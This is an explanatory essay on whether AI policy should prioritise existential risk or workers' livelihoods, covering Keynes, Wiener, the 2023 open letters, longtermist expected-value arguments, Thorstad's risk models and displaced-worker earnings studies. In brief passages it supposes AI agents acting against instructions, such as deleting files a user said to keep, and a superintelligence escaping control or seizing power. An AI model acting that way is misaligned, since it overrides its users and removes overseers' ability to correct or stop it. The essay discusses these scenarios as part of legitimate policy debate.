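# Is advanced AI a question about the long-run future or about workers' livelihoods now?

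## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. As companies make it more capable, people who worry about the consequences disagree over which should come first. The long-horizon view is that the priority should be AI's effect on humanity's long-run future, including whether humanity survives. The near-term view is that the priority should be AI's present and imminent effects on people, above all on workers' income. The combined view is that the two concerns share causes or remedies, and that governments and campaigners should handle them together.

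The two sides use different terms. People concerned with the long-run future speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. One such risk they fear comes from superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. It might pursue an aim its makers did not intend, and people could no longer stop or correct it. Economists and unions speak of displacement, when a worker loses a job because AI now does the work, and of technological unemployment, when economies shed labour faster than they find new uses for it.

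### Two contrasts in one question

The dispute conflates two contrasts. One is between philosophical concerns (what should become of humanity) and economic ones (who can earn a living). The other is between the future and the present. Either kind of concern can be about the future or the present, though it is easy to assume that the philosophical ones are about the future and the economic ones about the present.

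| | Present or imminent | Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Philosophical** | An AI agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone | A superintelligence escapes human control for good |
| **Economic** | An employer replaces some of its call-centre staff with a chatbot | AI does all paid work more cheaply than people can |

Public argument mostly contrasts a future superintelligence that escapes human control with call-centre workers losing their jobs now. Full automation of work is also an economic concern, but it lies in the future and may never happen. An AI agent that acts against its instructions today may do little harm if it only loses a folder of files, but it shows on a small scale the same fault that people fear in a superintelligence.

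"Philosophical" only loosely describes the long-run concerns, since much of the work on keeping AI under control is engineering. How much weight to give future people is a philosophical question, and many on the long-run side rely on longtermism, the ethical view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The economic concerns are also partly philosophical, because they raise the question of what people would do without paid work.

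### Keynes and Wiener

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) described technological unemployment as a "new disease", caused by people discovering ways to economise on labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He had first given the essay as a talk in 1928, so the idea predates the Depression. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, contrasts technological unemployment with the unemployment of a slump, which comes from a temporary breakdown of the economy and which governments could counter using Keynes's later *General Theory*.

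Keynes thought technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and focused on the long-run effect of compound growth. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies roughly sevenfold in a century, and he predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic cares. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" and suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work.

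In this scheme, job loss is a temporary problem, while the search for purpose is a lasting one. The scheme depends on a supposition Keynes made almost in passing, that people would be eight times better off "on the average". An average can rise eightfold while people whose labour nobody needs gain nothing, and much of the present worry about livelihoods concerns that possibility. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his forecast about work itself "far off the mark".

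His permanent problem has held up better. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. A majority would leave their job if they could have their current salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth would stay even if offered up to 120 per cent of it. A third of workers valued the job for its own sake, while just over a quarter worked mainly for money. The offer was hypothetical, and the survey was supported by Google DeepMind, an AI company with an interest in the subject. Still, a scheme that replaced wages would probably leave some workers without something they value.

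Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, had both worries. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) told Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that a large corporation had asked him whether to go into automatic control devices. He would have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from photocells and thermometers, turns shafts in response, and checks their position. He wrote that such machines would lead to "the factory without employees", and that under the existing organisation of industry the unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced factories to replace mobilised workers. He turned the corporation down and offered to back the union whether it chose to help produce the machines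 and secure the profits for an organisation dedicated to labour, or to try to suppress the idea altogether.

According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an online review of his forecasts, Wiener's approaches to unions never produced the joint planning he wanted. From the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Over the long run, though, automation does not seem to have raised overall unemployment nearly as much as he had feared. His forecast was partly right, and either side of today's argument can cite it.

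Eleven years after the letter, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) discussed machines that learn. Draughts programs could already beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener saw two dangers in such machines. A machine may act so fast that people find out too late that they should have switched it off. It may also do what they specified when they wanted something else, and this fault could cause either a commercial accident or a catastrophe. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules could win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started had better make certain beforehand that they have given it "the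 purpose which we really desire".

### The quarrel of 2023

Few people since Wiener have given both warnings. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes tensions that had existed for several years and became public in March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. In the same list of questions, the signatories asked whether people should automate away all the jobs and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

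Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose paper the letter cited. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from the actions of the people and corporations who deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

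On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already felt, but the statement did not mention them. The machine-learning group fast.ai published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which distinguished important problems from urgent ones. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

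In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude ceiling for a species-threatening risk, and denied that anyone had shown AI to be that safe. They took no side on whether the danger is real.

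This is a good answer to the editors' dismissal of existential risk, but a weaker one to their concern about attention, because people can attend to both problems and still may not. The distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms, needs evidence about where attention and money go.

Trade unions joined the dispute that autumn, when the British government invited officials and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The TUC (the federation of British trade unions) and two campaign groups organised an open letter signed by more than 100 organisations, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) published on 30 October in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories protested that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI in favour of speculation about remote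 dangers. For them, the risk was "being fired from your job by algorithm", an unfair loan decision, or police surveillance.

Job displacement is barely on that list. Being fired by an algorithm is a different problem from being replaced by one, and much of what the critics of 2023 called present harm was bias, surveillance and bad treatment. The claim about livelihoods has since become blunter. On 3 December 2026 In These Times, an American magazine with a long interest in labour, published *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, whose subheading called the AI industry "already a disaster for workers", whether it booms or busts.

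Some people on each side rejected the choice between present harms and future risks. The organisations behind the Bletchley letter wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". On the safety side, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In October 2025, the signatories of a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence named economic upheaval as a danger along with loss of control and extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

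### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Part of the quarrel comes from the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things, often several at once:

- capabilities: whether to study the AI of today or much more advanced systems
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future
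- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to favour the very large ones

Each is a spectrum, and a problem can sit near one end of one and far along another.

Concerns about jobs and about loss of control both cover a range of AI capabilities. Today's systems can displace some workers, but replacing nearly all workers would require far more advanced ones. Loss of control could involve a current agent that ignores an instruction or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. The impacts also vary in how long they last. A layoff is immediate, but its effects may be long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and a lasting fall in workers' bargaining power would be an example. Loss of control could lead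 to anything from a contained malfunction, which may be over within a day, to extinction, which is permanent.

The near-term view looks strongest on certainty. Anyone can count layoffs, even if it is hard to establish that AI caused them, whereas an AI catastrophe has no precedent. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But mass unemployment from AI is also a forecast, and Wiener's experience shows how such forecasts can fail. Anyone who sets loss of control aside as speculative faces the same objection if they base the case for workers on full automation. The long-run view is stronger on extremity, since extinction is worse than any recession. Permanent joblessness for most of the world's people would fall between the two, much closer to catastrophe than the phrase "near-term harm"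 suggests.

So neither job loss nor loss of control is near or far on all four counts. Bristow and colleagues add that the label "long-term" implies farsightedness, while "near-term" can make people who care about inequality sound shortsighted. They also think the labels are inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do significant harm within a decade.

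In Prunkl and Whittlestone's account, the disagreement is partly moral and partly factual. Some people believe we have a special obligation to people alive today, or to the worst off. Others disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it now. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure which of these differences is at issue. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon, and so was not the threat the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was to work on at the time.

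### Assessing a risk and the politics of risk

Even when everyone is clear about dates and probabilities, people can still confuse the assessment of a risk with the politics of risk. Sætra and Danaher (2023) separate the two in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*.

Risk assessors estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, then place it on a grid with those two axes. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put runaway AI that ends humanity at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination by automated systems at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A manager using such a grid addresses several risks at once. For example, a chemical company guards against spills this year while also preparing for the possible failure of its whole business model.

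A manager can tolerate a risk, treat it, end the activity that causes it, or transfer it to someone else. Sætra and Danaher remark that transfer is a nice option for corporations but not for society. A company that automates its work and leaves its former staff to the welfare system has transferred the cost of displacement to society.

The politics of risk concerns the effects of talking about a danger, including who gains, who sets the agenda and which remedies come to seem natural. It includes framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its causes, victims and remedies stand out and others recede. Many of the attacks on the extinction statement are also about the politics of risk. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "regulatory interference" by an elite that wanted to protect its position. Mark Riedl, another computer scientist, objected that focusing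 on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter.

Such charges may be true and still have no bearing on whether the assessment is right. The danger could be real even if AI executives profit from talk of extinction, and union members may be losing their jobs even though their union has an interest in protecting them. A sound estimate of probability also doesn't settle who should have a seat at a summit.

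The grid's obvious limit is that somebody has to fill in the likelihoods. The two camps would give very different estimates for uncontrollable AI, whose probability Bristow and colleagues consider arguably one of the root differences between them. Sætra and Danaher also concede that some critics would refuse the exercise. The linguist Emily Bender holds that people preoccupied with existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru links their outlook to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher see at most a slim chance that such critics would accept a truce of convenience over a few shared aims, such as auditing algorithms and banning military AI.

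## The case for putting the long-run future first

On Sætra and Danaher's grid, AI that ends humanity falls in the corner for low likelihood and very high impact. People who hold the long-horizon view think this corner deserves the most attention. They usually argue from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If enough is at stake, even an unlikely outcome can dominate the sum.

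The argument has four steps:

1. The future could hold far more people than are alive today.
2. Extinction is irreversible, so it would cost all of those lives as well as the present ones.
3. AI may cause extinction or some other permanent catastrophe, and people can do things now that make this less likely.
4. Even a small reduction in that probability therefore has a very large expected value, larger than other uses of the same money or effort.

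Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave an early version of this argument about space, not AI. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that making sure humanity eventually settles them matters much more than doing it quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody today could realistically change the date by more than years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Anyone who accepts this should prefer to delay AI if that makes it safer.

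### How large the numbers are

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made the argument more exact and less dependent on space travel. They hold that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the next hundred years or so. These decisions include how a society should spend unrestricted money and which career a graduate should take. Strong longtermism goes further than longtermism, which makes the long-run future only one key priority. Both views look much further ahead than calls for a long view of climate change or poverty, which usually concern decades or perhaps a century (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*).

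If humanity lasts about a million years, in line with other mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, there will be 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future people. That is the lowest of three estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for small chances that people settle other planets or that conscious digital minds exist. Small chances of a very large future can greatly raise the expected number of people. A 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the lowest estimate by about 100, while a 50 per cent chance of no future at all only halves it.

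The size of the future matters to what people should do now only if some effects of their actions last. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some can, because certain conditions persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, but AI could produce others in which people survive. An AI that had seized power could copy itself, watch everyone and never die. A dictator who got superintelligence first could use it to crush every rebellion, then leave it in charge after his death. If people can now influence which of these conditions the world settles into, the effects could last as long as civilisation.

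In 2013 Bostrom argued that even a minute reduction in extinction risk has enormous expected value. Greaves and MacAskill compare such reductions with one of the best-evidenced ways to help people now. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by one in 100,000. These are the lives that $100 would save in expectation:

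| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate of the future's size, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets, by a factor of 4,000. But it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, and by 2012 a $71 million NASA survey had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth ones at least a kilometre across. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" of cost-effectiveness.

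Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 per cent is cautious. In a survey they cite of 352 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from human-level AI was 5 per cent. *High risk, low reward* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes by 2100 at "one in six". But no survey supports the claim that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill also rely on the work being neglected. They reported that the only major foundation to make it a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year. They were unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long-run future.

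### Counting only people alive now

Many people reject the first step because they don't think it harms anyone if a happy person never comes to exist. A separate argument counts only people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. That reduction is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that any particular policy would cut the risk by that much. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would happen while today's people are still alive, which depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous.

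Eight million lives is a large number, but not an astronomical one. Bostrom also considered counting only people alive today. He estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average, which he placed in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counts this way should therefore treat existential risk as very important without letting it override everything else.

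The comparison with bednets is much closer if only people alive today count. If $1 billion lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, it saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the money still removes a hundredth of it, the cost falls to $250 per life. So for anyone who sets future generations aside, the case for putting AI catastrophe first depends heavily on how likely it is. If 100 trillion future lives are counted too, AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets, in expectation, at either probability.

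Counting only present people also weakens the case for delay. Bostrom pointed out that if advanced technology could greatly extend life, people alive today would have a reason to want it soon, and would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. So two people who both fear extinction from AI could disagree about whether to slow it down.

Greaves and MacAskill have another answer to those who doubt that it is bad for people never to exist. A future under a hostile or tyrannical superintelligence might have as many people as a good one, and almost everyone agrees that it is better for future people to live well than badly. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that different people would exist in each future, so nobody would be better off in the good one. Greaves and MacAskill find this view implausible, and it would also undercut most of the case for limiting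 climate change.

### Price's low bar

*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) expands on Price and Connelly's reply to *Nature*'s editors that a disastrous enough failure deserves attention even if it is improbable. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had told investigators that it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

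Price argues that when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too. Nobody should need proof that a launch will fail before postponing it, and an emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. By the same reasoning, people who want to set aside existential risk from AI need a much stronger case than those who want to investigate it.

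Price answers the complaint that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe by noting that no large trials existed for the *Challenger* either, and that risk managers routinely rely on contested expert judgement. This is fair, but the comparison is loose. The Thiokol engineers were warning about a component they knew well and a launch the next day, whereas AI researchers disagree about systems that nobody has built. Price acknowledges both differences. The 2023 preprint of *Big Bang, Low Bar* also discloses that he has a professional interest in the subject, as he was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

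His conclusion is more modest than longtermism's. Clearing a low bar shows that a risk deserves serious study, but not that it should rank above other risks that would also clear it, such as permanent mass unemployment.

His comparison with rockets and aircraft also helps explain why people who take the long-term view resist the label "philosophical". Price cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article that traced the fear of AI catastrophe to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". People who hold the long-term view see a practical problem, more like a faulty seal than a puzzle in ethics. Greaves and MacAskill are philosophers, but they want to fund technical work and policy, particularly to get countries and companies to cooperate. They need a view about future generations only to support their further claim that slightly reducing the danger matters more than almost anything else.

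### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, the 1,000 people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that you should take such gambles however small the chance, provided the prize is large enough.

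In a story by Bostrom, a mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2020) turns the story against longtermists, with a mugger who draws on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

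Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They reply first that the alternatives are also hard to accept, citing work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. In a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit, each gamble could be very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offer a much larger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must, at some point in the series, refuse a tiny drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

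They also deny that the probabilities are tiny. On their estimate, $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to guard against much smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. They are less confident that this reply works for individual donors, since a $10,000 donation might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

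This second reply is better, at least for governments and large funders, if their estimate is roughly right. It still relies on some very small probabilities, because the figure of 10²⁴ lives depends on slight chances of space settlement and digital minds. Longtermists who are uncomfortable with that can use the lower figure of 10¹⁴ instead, in which case their argument rests almost entirely on AI.

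### Not knowing what will help

Philosophers use the word cluelessness for the worry that nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the distant future. In its simplest form, the worry applies to every action, since even a shopping trip may change which people exist centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Funding for AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that the funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

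A harder version of the problem involves considerations nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to secure the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and would have overlooked the value of science. They reply that people can only act on what they know, and can leave room in their estimates for what they may have missed. A society that trusts none of its options could also pay for research into better ones, or save its money in a fund for later.

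Despite these replies, safety work might still make things worse. Greaves and MacAskill give detecting and deflecting asteroids as a relatively robust example of reducing extinction risk. But according to *High risk, low reward*, Ord and other leading pessimists think researching deflection would be a mistake, because the same technology could push an asteroid towards the Earth. AI safety research could backfire in a similar way if it made systems easier to sell and so hastened the development of more dangerous ones.

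Greaves and MacAskill also test what it would take for AI safety spending to do less good than bednets. Even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion would have to remove only 0.001 per cent of that chance. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. However, the test covers only cases in which the money does some good, so it doesn't address the possibility that the money does harm. Their case is more convincing for measures that would lower the risk within a few years, when people can still check the results, than for plans to influence the next thousand years.

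### Discounting the future

Economists often count a benefit for less the later it comes. One reason is that future people may be richer, so extra money would do less for them. Longtermists can accept that reason. The objection to their view rests on pure time preference, which means giving people's welfare less weight merely because it lies in the future. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one 21,000th of a life today, and a steady population that lasted forever would count for no more than about a hundred years of that population at full weight.

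Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. They reply that moral philosophers almost universally reject such a preference. Economists are more divided, and Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38 per cent endorsed a zero rate.

On a milder view, people may favour their contemporaries, as they favour their own families, without discounting more and more steeply for each extra century. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would reverse their conclusion. Their lowest estimate, 100 trillion future people, supports them because it is more than 12,000 times the 8 billion now alive. Even if each future person counted for a hundredth as much as a living person, the future would still count for more than 100 times as much as the present.

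Longtermists have to accept one more reason to discount the future, which is that future people may never exist. Any constant risk of extinction shrinks the expected future just as a discount rate does. Some economists have used 0.1 per cent a year for this risk, but *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that that figure is at least ten times too high.

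### If the risk never falls

Thorstad (2022) worked out the consequences in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He accepts expected value and the importance of future people for the sake of argument, so none of the replies above affects his result.

Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is then

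V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries if r is 20 per cent, but nearly a thousand if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and that later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, V, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

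fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving a risk of 2 per cent. The same fractional cut removes more risk when the risk is high, but the people who survive probably won't last long. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. This is awkward for anyone who argues both that the danger is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

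Thorstad tried more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, gains about 0.56v.

AI safety could still be a good use of money under this result. Suppose that total risk is 20 per cent per century, that AI accounts for half of it, and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of AI's share. Total risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, or one part in 200, so the gain is v/200. If a century contains 10 billion lives, that is 50 million lives at $20 each, far less than the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the future held 100 trillion people, the same reduction would be worth 100 billion lives. Thorstad's model removes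 most of that astronomical value, so the comparison with other causes depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how far spending can reduce the risk.

To restore the astronomical value, risk must be high now and much lower later. Otherwise a humanity that escapes disaster from AI will soon meet some other disaster, and the vast populations in the first step of the argument will almost certainly never exist. Thorstad calls the idea that risk will fall the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, a cut in this century's risk pays off fully only if humanity also survives the other N − 1. Its main benefit is then

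fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × the value of a safe future

With a 20 per cent risk during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the following, according to *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
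| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the argument for putting the long-run future first works only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is very great. A person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life after that, should do a lot to survive the weekend. If the same danger lasted all year, that person would be wiser to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts the reasons given for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hoped humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how that would cut the risk by the enormous factor the argument requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas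 AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous through technological progress. He adds that societies may not spend their money as well as the model assumes.

Longtermists may not need to show that a fall in risk is likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog Reflective Altruism, argues that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. In the most favourable case above, 1 per cent of 160v is 1.6v, which is still 16 times what the same cut gains under constant risk. Thorstad answers that this uncertainty might force longtermists to give up three to ten orders of magnitude, which would leave them much less room for their other doubtful assumptions. He adds that it matters what kind of fall in risk has the small probability. A permanent fall by a factor of 10,000 within 200 years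 would help longtermists greatly, but a later or smaller one would help much less.

Yetter-Chappell is right that doubt about the hypothesis doesn't reduce its contribution to zero. But even a 1 per cent chance needs some support, and longtermists can't provide it just by noting that the stakes would be high.

For AI in particular, the most relevant reason to expect risk to fall is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by placing civilisation under one authority able to manage every other risk. *High risk, low reward* leaves this aside as too large for a single paper. The possibility fits Greaves and MacAskill's claim that a superintelligence could keep power for as long as civilisation lasts. But anyone who relies on this possibility must expect AI to be both a leading danger of this century and the means of ending the dangerous period. They must also accept a concentration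 of power that, in the wrong hands, Greaves and MacAskill count among the catastrophes to prevent.

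## The case for putting workers' livelihoods first

Most adults live on wages, their own or those of someone in their household. If employers no longer want their work, they soon lose most of their income, and savings or state benefits usually replace only part of it. This argument for the near-term view doesn't depend on how many centuries humanity has left.

The people who lose their jobs to AI can be identified. In a calculation like Greaves and MacAskill's, a lost job is one small loss in the total. On the near-term view, a claims clerk whose employer replaces her with software has a complaint against somebody in particular, and she can demand that her employer or government justify the decision to her. A larger benefit to other people a thousand years from now doesn't answer that complaint.

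Governments also know many of the remedies. Some have run unemployment insurance for about a century, and many require employers to give notice or severance pay. These measures may be too small for AI's effects on work. But officials can find out within a year or two whether a payment reached the people who needed it, while nobody can check that quickly whether a grant for AI safety made extinction less likely.

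The case is also about power, because the workers who would be harmed have little say over the technology. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed in October before selling shares to the public, shows who will control the company. Its seven co-founders will jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A trust, whose members are to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, will elect most of the board. The company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A clerk who loses her job to Claude is one of the people affected, but she has no vote. Few companies give outsiders a vote, but the lack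 of one matters more when the company hopes to sell a substitute for their work.

### What losing a job costs

Losing a job would matter much less if people soon found another that paid as well. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania administrative records to follow people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left while it was shedding a large part of its workforce. They compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs, so that the loss would include the pay rises the displaced workers missed.

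The displaced workers' earnings started to slip about three years before they left their jobs, as their employers got into trouble, and then fell steeply. Six years after leaving, they were still losing about a quarter of their old pay, compared with what they would otherwise have earned. The losses varied little by age and sex, and more by local labour market and old industry, but even people who found jobs at similar firms lost a lot. The true average loss may be larger, because the study left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without earnings.

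Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up the earnings men lost over 20 years after a mass layoff. They included only men who had been in their job for at least three years, and discounted later losses by 5 per cent a year. On average, the men lost 1.4 years of their former earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

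For a man who earned $50,000 a year, these averages come to:

| | Strong labour market (unemployment below 6%) | Weak labour market (above 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in years of former pay | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Loss in dollars, discounted to the date of the layoff | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| The same loss spread evenly over 20 years | $5,600 a year (11% of pay) | $11,200 a year (22% of pay) |

The last row uses a 5 per cent discount rate, at which $1 a year for 20 years is worth about $12.46 at the start. Real losses are larger in the early years and smaller later.

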